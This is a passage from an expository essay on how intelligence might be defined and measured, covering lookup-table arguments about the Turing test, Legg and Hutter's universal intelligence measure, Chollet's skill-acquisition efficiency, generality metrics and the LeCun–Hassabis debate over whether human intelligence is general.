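The times in seconds are a little misleading, because Turing's test uses typing. At 40 words a minute, the 27 seconds would stretch to more than two minutes. The limit of about 90 words is more informative, because it hardly depends on pace. If the table has to branch only on the judge's words, the whole conversation could be roughly twice as long. But the estimate of five bits a word describes ordinary English, and if the judge tries odd combinations of words, the table would reach its size limit in fewer words. Even with these adjustments, the table could not cover an hour's conversation.

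### Twenty numbers on a sheet of paper

Nobody knows exactly what a mechanism for conversation has to contain, so it is hard to describe the alternative to a table. The computer scientist Hector Levesque avoids this difficulty in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) by choosing a simpler task. Searle held that he could memorise the Chinese room's rule book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque replies that this depends on what is in the book.

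In Levesque's version, a person who can't add sits in a room, receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to return their sum using a book of instructions. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number on the list gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and so on until the twentieth number gives the subsection that contains the sum. Someone using Book A produces correct sums but isn't adding.

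The question fits on one page and the answer has at most twelve digits, but Book A would need (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>200</sup>, entries. Even if the universe had 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, as Levesque assumes, each atom would have to store 10<sup>100</sup> numbers.

Book B does the same job and is about as long as a pamphlet. It contains a table of 100 entries, giving the sum of each pair of single digits, and four short procedures for using it. The person adds up the right-hand column, writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column and repeats. Suppose all twenty numbers are 9,999,999,999. The first column comes to 180, so the person writes 0 and carries 18. The second comes to 198, so they write 8 and carry 19. Every later column comes to 199, and the final answer is 199,999,999,980. The calculation takes 600 lookups. Levesque says that a person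 who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they don't know they are adding.

Levesque also describes Book C, which comes with a device that stores the sums of all 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers. In 2009 he thought a device of this size was about the limit of what anyone could build. The person keeps a running total and uses the device to add each new number to it, with some extra instructions for carrying. Despite the table's size, Levesque still counts the procedure as addition. It treats each ten-digit number as a single digit, much as Book B treats 7 or 8.

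So a mechanism can store a huge number of answers and still compute. Levesque thinks the important difference is that Books B and C can be extended to longer lists with only small changes, while Book A can't. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device could do it in one step, and using it wouldn't amount to knowing how to add.

Levesque claims that any feasible method for the full task would have to break the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results, and that we would call this addition however strange it looked. He compares it with a multiplication method published in 1962 that needs far fewer steps than the one children learn but is still multiplication. His claim seems plausible, though he doesn't prove it. He also argues that conversation in Chinese should be at least as hard to fake as adding twenty numbers, because it is much more complex. This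 argument is less secure, because a vague or evasive remark can pass as a sensible reply, while a sum is either right or wrong.

### Why a smaller table would fail

An incomplete table could pass one particular test if it happened to contain the conversation that takes place, but this is very unlikely when the judge can choose freely what to ask. If Book A held only 10<sup>20</sup> of its 10<sup>200</sup> answers, the chance that it contained the answer to a randomly chosen list would be one in 10<sup>180</sup>.

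*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) extends this to systems that sometimes fail. Suppose a system can reply sensibly to no more than half of all possible sequences of remarks, and judges try 1,000 sequences chosen at random. The chance that it does well on more than three-quarters of them is less than one in 10<sup>27</sup>. A system that does that well can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of all the sequences. A table covering only half of them would need half as many entries, but this saves only one bit, the equivalent of 0.06 seconds of talk.

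Real judges are more predictable than judges who choose their remarks at random, however. They say hello, ask about the weather and repeat questions that other people have asked. A table of common exchanges could therefore do much better than these figures suggest, at least for the first few turns. The calculation rules out a table only when the questions vary enough that nobody could have prepared for most of them.

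### Cost as a difference between mechanisms

Book A and Book B give the same answers, so a description of the mapping can't distinguish them, but a description of the resources they need can. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers should pay more attention to such resources. Complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations need, distinguishes polynomial from exponential growth. In polynomial growth, the resources needed rise as a fixed power of the length of the task, so doubling the length might multiply them by four or eight. In exponential growth, every added step multiplies them again. Adding one more number to the list makes Book A ten billion times larger but gives someone using Book B only a little more work.

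Aaronson applies this to claims that no computer could ever converse like a person. He generously supposes that two people exchange at most 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table covering every such exchange would be finite, like Block's, so a computer could in principle use it. Anyone who says that a computer can't pass the test must therefore mean that passing would take too many resources. They could speculate that, like the table, every program able to pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this in 2011. Language models now hold conversations thousands of words long on real hardware, which is strong evidence against it.

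Aaronson also describes how other writers have answered Searle by appealing to the computing resources a program needs. They agree that a giant table wouldn't understand anything, but say that a compact, efficient program would be different, because its success could only be explained if it represents concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson notes that this makes having a mind depend on whether the resources needed grow polynomially or exponentially, and says he is reluctant to take a position on that.

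Aaronson's discussion of knowledge suggests a more modest use for computing time. Most people who can multiply can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but they would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, although the same fact answers both questions. He proposes that knowing something often means having a method that answers a family of questions in a reasonable time. By that standard, a person with Book B knows how to add lists of numbers, whether or not they have a mind in any further sense.

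### What the calculations establish

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, and this still protects his argument against the behaviourist definition of intelligence, as Shieber accepted in 2006. Shieber's 2014 conclusion that the memorising-machine objection is invalid is right about the Turing test as evidence in the actual world, but it doesn't save the definition.

Block's suggestion that something like his machine might really be built is harder to defend. He thought a smaller vocabulary, a tree structure and some technical ingenuity might make it small enough, but the first two still leave it far too large. He also imagined a region where matter is infinitely divisible and creatures the size of electrons could record the tapes. Shieber's limit wouldn't apply there, but no such region is known. A real system that converses sensibly for an hour with a judge who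 can ask anything isn't looking up whole conversations.

Such a system must exploit regularities in the task that let one piece of machinery serve many inputs. Carrying digits works because every column of a sum follows the same rule. The system may not use the same regularities as a person would. It could rely on statistical patterns that people never notice, or combine a large store of prepared answers with a little computation, as Book C does. Being compact isn't enough for intelligence either. ELIZA was compact and had a reply to any message, since asking people to say more about their fathers works whatever they have said about them. Shieber proposes that a system is intelligent if it is compact and has a general capacity to reply sensibly. The size calculations support the claim that real systems that pass are compact, but they don't show that these two conditions are enough for intelligence.

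A large number of inputs also does not make a system general. Book B correctly answers 10<sup>200</sup> different questions, far more than anyone could ask, but all of them are requests to add up a list.

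## Measures that score performance and measures that score learning

A measure of general intelligence has to count something other than how many questions a system can answer. Since 2007, researchers have proposed several such measures. Some score how well a system performs across many tasks, and others score how efficiently it learned to perform them. A complete answer table scores extremely well on measures of performance but very badly on measures of learning.

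### Reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter start from their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a mapping from everything that has happened so far to the next action. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the coins strongly favour heads, a good agent will notice and switch to guessing two. Nobody has to explain the goal, because the agent learns it from the rewards, much as animals learn when trainers reward them with food.

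V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For most strings of a trillion random digits, no program that prints the string is much shorter than the string itself. The weight 2<sup>−K</sup> halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

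Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People who set intelligence tests ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 and mark 10 as correct. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next number is 58. They prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter want agents to score highly on average if they use Occam's razor well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, though, because equal weights across infinitely many environments wouldn't add up to a finite total.

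### Specialists, generalists and the choice of weights

Suppose there were only four environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

| Agent | Reward in each environment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.469 |
| Specialist in the third | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.125 |
| Specialist in the first | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

Deep Blue resembles the specialist in the third environment, except that chess has a far smaller weight. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add less than 10<sup>−301</sup> to the score. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue ranks below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Nine times out of ten this learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It can exploit simple patterns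 in a great many environments, while Deep Blue can exploit almost none outside chess.

The specialist in the first environment is a bigger problem, because it beats the generalist but is useless at everything else. The full measure has a similar bias. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. 100 bits is about twelve characters of ordinary computer text, so a high score is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle something as complicated as a conversation.

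The weights also depend on the programming language, which is set by an idealised computer called the reference machine. In another language, the first environment might need three bits and the third only one. The two specialists would then swap scores, and the generalist would stay at 0.469. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could alter the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

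Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction the effect can be as large as one likes. Their main example is AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. But whatever AIXI does first, one can define an environment that permanently gives no reward after that action and full reward after any other. One can then choose a reference machine for the measure that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

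Changing the reference machine normally makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity, because it adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a long string. But the weights are powers of two, so a change that adds ten bits to the complexity of every ordinary environment divides the weight of each by about a thousand.

Nobody would seriously choose a reference machine built around a single trap, so the proof gives no reason to call Deep Blue generally intelligent. It shows that someone has to decide which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter consider requiring a short translation between any proposed machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

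### A table that reproduces learning

Deep Blue scores badly because it can't adapt, but Legg and Hutter accept that an answer table could score very well. They reply to Block that "we simply do not care whether the agent is efficient", and that what matters is its ability to solve a huge range of problems. They also argue that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

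Leike and Hutter show how to build such a table, using a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. The table records what any chosen agent would do in every situation that could arise during a fixed number of steps from the start, and after that it can do anything. If each step counts half as much as the one before, a table covering ten steps scores within 0.001 of the original agent. With four possible signals from the environment at each step, that table needs 349,525 entries. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, a table that comes as close has to cover 688 steps and needs more than 10<sup>413</sup> entries. A high score over a long test is therefore good evidence that a real agent is not a table, for the same reason that Shieber's calculations are. But a table of that size would still get the score.

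The table also reproduces the original agent's learning. In the coin game, its entry would be "guess two" if two heads had come up in fifteen of the last twenty rounds, and "guess one" if the history were more even. An observer would think the agent had noticed the bias. A score based only on actions and rewards can't distinguish learning from a recording of learning, unless the test runs longer than the recording.

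### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

Chollet argues that if nobody limits what developers build into a system or how much data they use, they can make it as skilled as they like without making it any better at handling the unfamiliar. They can hand-code the skill, as when an engineer writes a chatbot's answer to every query it might receive. They can also use data. For example, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and respond to any new situation by repeating the action from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but adding more would never improve its crude way of handling new ones.

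Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. It played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game and beat top human players. But it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. Leaving out the averaging over possible courses of lessons, each task contributes:

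value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

A task's value is how much the person measuring cares about it. Chollet measures the other ingredients, except skill, using the shortest program that does the task well enough. Built-in knowledge is the share of that program that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information in the lessons. If the system fails to absorb some of that information, it counts again when the lesson is repeated. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program supplied by neither the initial system nor the simplest rule that fits the lessons.

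Suppose four systems end up equally good at a task whose shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long, and that value and skill are both 1. The first system starts with 200 bits of the program and gets another 300 from its lessons, which leaves 500 to work out, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The second starts with the same 200 bits but learns more slowly, and needs so much repetition that its experience adds up to 800 bits. It scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. An engineer builds 600 bits into the third, so the same 300 bits of lessons leave only 100 to work out, and it scores 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. The fourth has the whole program built in, so it has nothing to work out and scores 0.

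The same applies to a complete answer table as to that last system, however the table came to exist. Chollet's measure therefore leads to the same conclusion about the table as Block's argument, and both require facts that behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Block would look at how a system processes information now, while Chollet would also have to find out what it started with and what training it had.

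Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn new things faster, but the adult can do far more and makes fewer mistakes. If intelligence is the efficiency of learning, what the adult already knows is skill, which counts only as evidence of past learning. This definition fits the way people talk about a quick pupil, but its drawback is that it fits less well with the way they talk about an experienced doctor whose judgement they trust in unusual cases.

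Separating knowledge from the ability to learn is also hard. Chollet treats innate strategies for learning as part of intelligence and innate facts about the world as knowledge to control for, but admits that the line between them is subjective. The brain's navigation system could count as either. The choice of tasks and the value given to each are subjective too, and Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people. He offers his definition as a guide for research, not as the "one true" definition, and he designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with it.

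### Separating generality from capability

Two systems with the same average score can be good at very different things. One might solve every easy problem and no hard ones, while the other solves some of each. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should try to measure generality in language models instead of intelligence. They build on a method that José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced in 2021.

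The method plots a system's success rate against the difficulty of the problems. The area under the curve is the system's capability. Its generality depends on how close the curve comes to a single step, with success on everything up to some level of difficulty and failure on everything above it. The formula for the departure from a step, called the spread, is:

spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of successes − capability))

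Generality is 1 divided by the spread. To compare tests with different scales, the researchers also convert it to a number from −1 to 1.

If problems are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10, a system that solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. The problems it solves have an average difficulty of 2.5, so its spread is 0 and its converted generality is 1. A system that solves half the problems at every level also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its converted generality is 0. A system that solves only the problems harder than 5 has the same capability, but its spread is about 7.1 and its converted generality is −1.

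Capability and generality were often only weakly correlated in the data that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues collected. They gave 23 mazes to 496 people, whose generality averaged 0.31 and was below zero for about 13%. The correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03. When 48 people continued series of letters such as a, d, g, j, their generality averaged 0.45 and the correlation was 0.36. Two computer programs built around regular steps through the alphabet had high capability on these puzzles but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the type they were built for and failed on easy series of other types. When people, monkeys and neural networks had to recognise distorted images, the correlation was 0.92, though the narrow range of difficulty in that experiment may explain much of it.

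These results are good evidence that a system can be capable without being general, but they depend on how the researchers measured difficulty. When they compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most general program was a type of decision tree under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine under the other.

Generality in this sense also depends on which problems are chosen. A calculator that adds any two numbers of up to ten digits, and fails on anything longer, is perfectly general over sums but still a narrow system. Before the method can show whether a system is generally intelligent, someone has to choose a wide enough range of tasks and put them all on one scale of difficulty.

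Dhar and colleagues say that generality is a firmer foundation than intelligence because measuring it doesn't require a fixed list of tasks or a hidden trait inside the system. They may be right about the hidden trait. But they first define generality as average performance across a range of tasks, then argue that an average isn't enough and switch to the measure based on spread. The two measures can give conflicting results. A system that solves all the easiest tasks and nothing else has a low average but very high generality on the spread-based measure.

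### Novel goals

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) draw on psychology to define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perceptual and cognitive processes. They define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. They would test a person with a new standardised task whose answers can be scored as right or wrong.

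The word "novel" separates intelligence from achievement and expertise, which a system can show on goals it has trained for. A student who has practised hundreds of past papers may do very well in an examination, but the result partly measures the practice. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the evidence supported artificial achievement and expertise more than artificial intelligence. They were judging the systems and tests of the time, and better evidence could overturn their conclusion without any change to the definition.

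The difficulty is deciding what counts as novel. Nearly every long chess game reaches a position that nobody has seen before, but winning at chess is not a new goal for a chess engine. A puzzle from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics is new in a different way from an algebra problem with new numbers. Chollet's generalisation difficulty is meant to quantify such differences, but it relies on shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general.

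Gignac and Szodorai describe artificial general intelligence in terms of shared variance, the extent to which systems that do well on some tests also do well on others. Shared variance describes a group of systems, so it can't by itself show that a particular system is general. A group could have high shared variance and still include one system that only plays chess.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They reject any single scale of generality. They argue that if someone listed every type of task, gave each a weight, and calculated that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, there would always be another list with other weights that was about as plausible and gave a very different result.

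Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this to matter more for AI than for people, because AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and far worse at others. For example, researchers can make an image classifier put a picture in the wrong category by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics had taken the mistakes as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

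They conclude that neither an absurd mistake on one task nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system has general intelligence. This follows if machines' abilities don't come in the same combinations as people's. But a pattern of mistakes across many kinds of task would be evidence against general intelligence, because it would show that the system can achieve a smaller range of goals than it seemed to.

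Some comparisons hold even without a single scale. In the example with four environments, an agent that earned half marks everywhere would beat one that earned quarter marks everywhere, whatever the weights. The ranking of the generalist and the specialists depends on the weights because each is better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. Their argument is strongest when two systems have very different strengths, in which case a list of what each can do is more informative than a total score.

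### Three systems compared

Three examples show how these measures differ. A chess engine plays chess superbly and does nothing else. A complete answer table, which couldn't physically exist, holds a good action for every situation that could arise within some time limit, across an enormous range of tasks. A slow learner starts with almost no knowledge and becomes moderately good at many tasks after very long practice.

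| What the measure scores | Chess engine | Complete answer table | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward across computable environments | Very low | Close to the maximum | In between |
| Efficiency in acquiring skill | About zero | About zero | Low, but the highest of the three |
| Capability and generality over many kinds of task | Low on both | The highest possible on both | Modest capability, perhaps high generality |
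| Capacity to achieve novel goals | Expertise only | Depends on what counts as novel | Some, if the test includes practice |
| Range of goals and environments | Very narrow | Very broad | Broad |

The chess engine isn't generally intelligent by any of the measures, at least with natural choices of tasks and weights. If chess made up a hundredth of the problems at each level of difficulty, the engine would solve 1% of them at every level, so it would have a tiny capability and a converted generality of 0. Someone who tested it only on chess problems could find it both capable and general, so the result depends mostly on the choice of tasks.

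The scores differ most for the table, which gets nearly full marks for reward and none for learning. Its score on novel goals depends on who the goals must be new to. A task may be new to the examiner and everyone else, but if the table has an entry for it, the answer was there before the examiner asked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition is unclear here because it mentions "the use of information", and they don't say whether looking up an entry counts as using information.

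The slow learner does best on measures of learning, even though the table outperforms it at every task the table covers. It would rank near the bottom on a test of novel goals that allowed only one attempt, but it might pass if it had years to practise.

The two measures give different answers to whether making a function bigger can make it intelligent. If a measure scores reward, a table becomes more intelligent whenever someone adds useful entries for another environment, even though it remains a list of answers. Adding entries makes no difference to a measure of skill acquisition, because each entry is another answer the system didn't have to work out. A bigger neural network could score higher on either measure, but to score higher for learning it would have to gain more skill from the same lessons and starting knowledge.

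### What a definition can settle

Once people agree on a definition of intelligence, some questions can be answered without an experiment. If intelligence is reward across computable environments, a large enough lookup table is intelligent, and anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the definition. The table isn't intelligent if intelligence is the efficiency of acquiring skill, but anyone who thinks an experienced adult's knowledge is part of their intelligence has a reason to object to that definition. Working out these consequences is useful because two people can agree on every fact about a system and still argue about whether it is intelligent, without noticing that they mean different things by the word.

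A definition can't show that its own choices are correct. Legg and Hutter stipulate that simple environments count for more, and Chollet stipulates that built-in knowledge counts against a system. Others have to stipulate which tasks to include, how to rank their difficulty, or when a goal is novel. Some choices are better than others because they fit clear cases more closely or make better predictions. But if intelligence is defined as earning reward, no test result could show that a system with a high reward score lacks intelligence.

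A definition also shouldn't be just a list of tests. The psychologist Edwin Boring said in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter object to this by comparing intelligence to randomness. A sequence of digits is random if it has no regularities, which no finite set of tests could confirm. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Similarly, a developer could build a system that passes any fixed set of intelligence tests without being intelligent.

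Which measure is more useful depends on what someone wants to know. A company that could list every job it would ever need done should choose the system that performs those jobs best, whether the system learned them or looked them up. But if a company expects jobs that nobody can describe yet, it needs evidence about how the system acquires skills. A high score on known jobs provides that evidence only if the answers weren't already in the system.

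## Whether human intelligence is general

Some researchers say that humans are specialised too, and that human intelligence looks general only to other humans. They reject the usual contrast between a chess engine and a person, who can play chess but can also cook, argue and learn to drive. If they are right, being specialised can't disqualify a machine from being intelligent, because it would disqualify people as well.

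Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for many years, is the best-known defender of the view that human intelligence is not general. He said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that its appearance in humans is "simply an illusion", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

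### Counting functions

In December 2025, LeCun supported this view with a calculation about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, deciding whether a scene contains a cat means mapping a million bits to a yes or a no. With only two bits, the input can take four values, and a mapping assigns a yes or a no to each, so there are 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, possible mappings. Three bits give 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, and a million bits give 2<sup>(2<sup>1,000,000</sup>)</sup>.

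A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, all of them take 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so the brain can represent at most 2<sup>(3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup>)</sup> mappings. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of possible mappings has 301,030. LeCun concludes that people can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible mappings, and so are highly specialised.

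The arithmetic is correct, but it leads to much the same conclusion about any physical system. By this count, a brain has enough settings to cover every yes-or-no mapping only for inputs of up to 51 bits, roughly a black-and-white picture seven pixels square. A computer that stored one bit in each of the universe's 10<sup>80</sup> atoms could do so only for inputs of up to 265 bits, or a picture sixteen pixels square. The calculation therefore shows that people lack universal intelligence, as every finite system does, but not that they are narrow compared with anything that could exist.

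Nearly all the mappings in LeCun's total also have no pattern. Each assigns yes or no to every scene as if at random, and the only way to describe one is to list its answers. An animal loses nothing useful by being unable to learn them.

### No free lunch

A similar point applies to learning. The no-free-lunch theorem, usually credited to David Wolpert and William Macready, shows that no learning method does better than any other on inputs it hasn't seen when performance is averaged over every possible function.

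Suppose a learner is trying to work out a yes-or-no function of two bits and has seen three of its four values:

| Input | Answer seen | "At least one bit is 1" | "Exactly one bit is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | No | No |
| 0, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1 | Not seen | Yes | No |

Of the 16 possible functions, these two still fit. Any guess the learner makes for the last input is right for exactly one of them. The same is true whichever three answers the learner has seen, so over all 16 functions every learner, including one that tosses a coin, is right half the time. With more bits there are more unseen inputs, but the average on them is still one half.

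A learner can do better than chance only if some functions are more likely than others. If "at least one" turned up nine times as often as "exactly one", a learner that guessed yes would be right 90% of the time. That guess relies on an assumption about the world, and the learner would do worse than chance in a world where "exactly one" was more common.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses the theorem to argue that true generality is impossible. It also argues that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will beat it.

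The theorem rules out a learner that is better than the rest at everything. But it averages over all functions equally, including the patternless ones, and by that measure a person does no better than random guessing. The average is therefore little help in judging whether human intelligence is general. The argument from resources works only if each task needs its own share of energy, but a child who spends a few years learning to read can then use that skill in thousands of other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure, but point out that it can also do harm when the tasks compete for the same parts of a network.

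### Structure that a learner can exploit

The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on what the functions worth learning have in common. Poggio (2026) proposes an answer in *A Perspective*. A function is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute it grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Poggio argues that any such function breaks down into a manageable number of small steps that each depend on only a few values. He calls this property sparse compositionality.

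For example, a table showing whether each string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s would have 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> rows. But a system can instead read the string one bit at a time and keep track of whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. Each step combines two bits, the record so far and the next bit, so its table has only four rows. By Poggio's figures, approximating a smooth function of 1,000 numbers to within 0.1 by standard methods could take about 10<sup>1,000</sup> adjustable values. If the function is built from parts that each take two numbers, the same formula gives about a hundred values for each part.

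Functions made of small steps are a tiny fraction of all functions, but they include everything a computer can compute in a reasonable time. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) go further, saying that without such structure no finite learner could generalise beyond its training data. On this view, most functions in the theorem's average are ones that no machine or animal could use, and a learner suited to functions made of small steps could do well on a great many of the others.

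However, a function that can be computed efficiently isn't always learnable. A modern cipher scrambles a message in a fraction of a second, but cryptographers design it so that nobody can work out the key from examples. Poggio's claim about learning deals with this by requiring that the data reveal the small steps, not just the final answers. Written text often does, since people write down their working. Poggio leaves open whether everything the brain does is efficiently computable. He thinks language and reasoning probably are, but emotions, drives and the regulation of the body may not be.

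### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from what people can and can't do. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess, because programmers can now write a much stronger player without great difficulty. In their view, he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. LeCun says people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

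They offer this as an example of Moravec's paradox. Walking feels easier to people than chess but is harder for machines. They think this is because evolution made people good at what mattered for survival. People overlook their own blind spots, so they mistake a set of specialised abilities for a general one.

The example shows that there is a low limit on how well people can play chess. But how well people can do a task is separate from how many tasks they can learn. Chess played no part in human evolution, yet a child can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a sensible game within weeks. This is evidence that human intelligence is general if generality requires only the ability to learn many unfamiliar tasks to a useful standard, but chess is evidence against it if generality requires performance close to the best possible. Goldfeder and colleagues mostly have this higher standard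 in mind, since they say that people can't adapt to many tasks "at a high level".

They propose replacing general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal of AI research. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. They expect progress to come from specialized systems, and say that different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry folding.

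This proposal is close to Chollet's, as they acknowledge, but it leaves out the part of his measure that subtracts built-in knowledge. Learning speed alone can mislead, because a system that already had the answers would seem to learn instantly. They also leave "useful" undefined. A system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would be generally intelligent by almost any ordinary definition, even if its designers called it something else.

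### General and universal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, because its architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He added that it is remarkable that humans invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk endorsed the reply.

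Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they haven't confused universal intelligence with the ability to learn any computable task. They deny that people have either. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

They are right that unlimited time and memory make the standard too easy to meet. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any program one step at a time, just as someone using Levesque's instructions can add twenty numbers. But so can a cheap computer, including one that only runs a chess engine. Carrying out someone else's program is also much easier than devising one.

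LeCun's count of functions has the opposite fault of setting a standard that nothing could meet. General intelligence, as most people use the term, falls between these two standards and concerns how wide a range of unfamiliar tasks a system can learn with the time and memory it has. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is relevant to that ability, unlike his point about Turing machines.

### Doing a task and building something that does it

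The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards used the no-free-lunch theorem more cautiously than LeCun. He accepted that the theorem covers all possible tasks, most of which nobody cares about. He also accepted that a machine could be as general as a human or somewhat more so. But he thought no single system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat with someone about their grandmother's latest visit.

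In *Response to Blake Richards*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked instead whether one system could *build* a system for folding proteins, build another for managing traffic, and so on. Folding proteins has little in common with managing traffic, but working out what kind of system would do either job, and then making it, takes many of the same skills, such as reading the research, finding the obstacles, hiring people and running tests. Byrnes imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann a library, a computer cluster and thirty years for each project. He thinks it would not be outlandish to expect von Neumann to succeed, though he doesn't claim to know that he would.

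Byrnes also separates two meanings of "general". In "Boston generally has nice weather", it means "not only on particular days", while in "a general proof" it means "in every case". He uses "artificial general intelligence" in the first sense, so a system can qualify even if there are some things it can't do.

AlphaFold, which Goldfeder and colleagues use as an example of a successful specialist, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person could. But people built AlphaFold, which can't build anything itself. Whether that makes people general depends on whether one counts a person together with the tools they make. Richards raised a similar question when he asked whether anyone would call a society whose members specialise in different things a general intelligence, and Byrnes said that he would.

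### Humans compared with other animals

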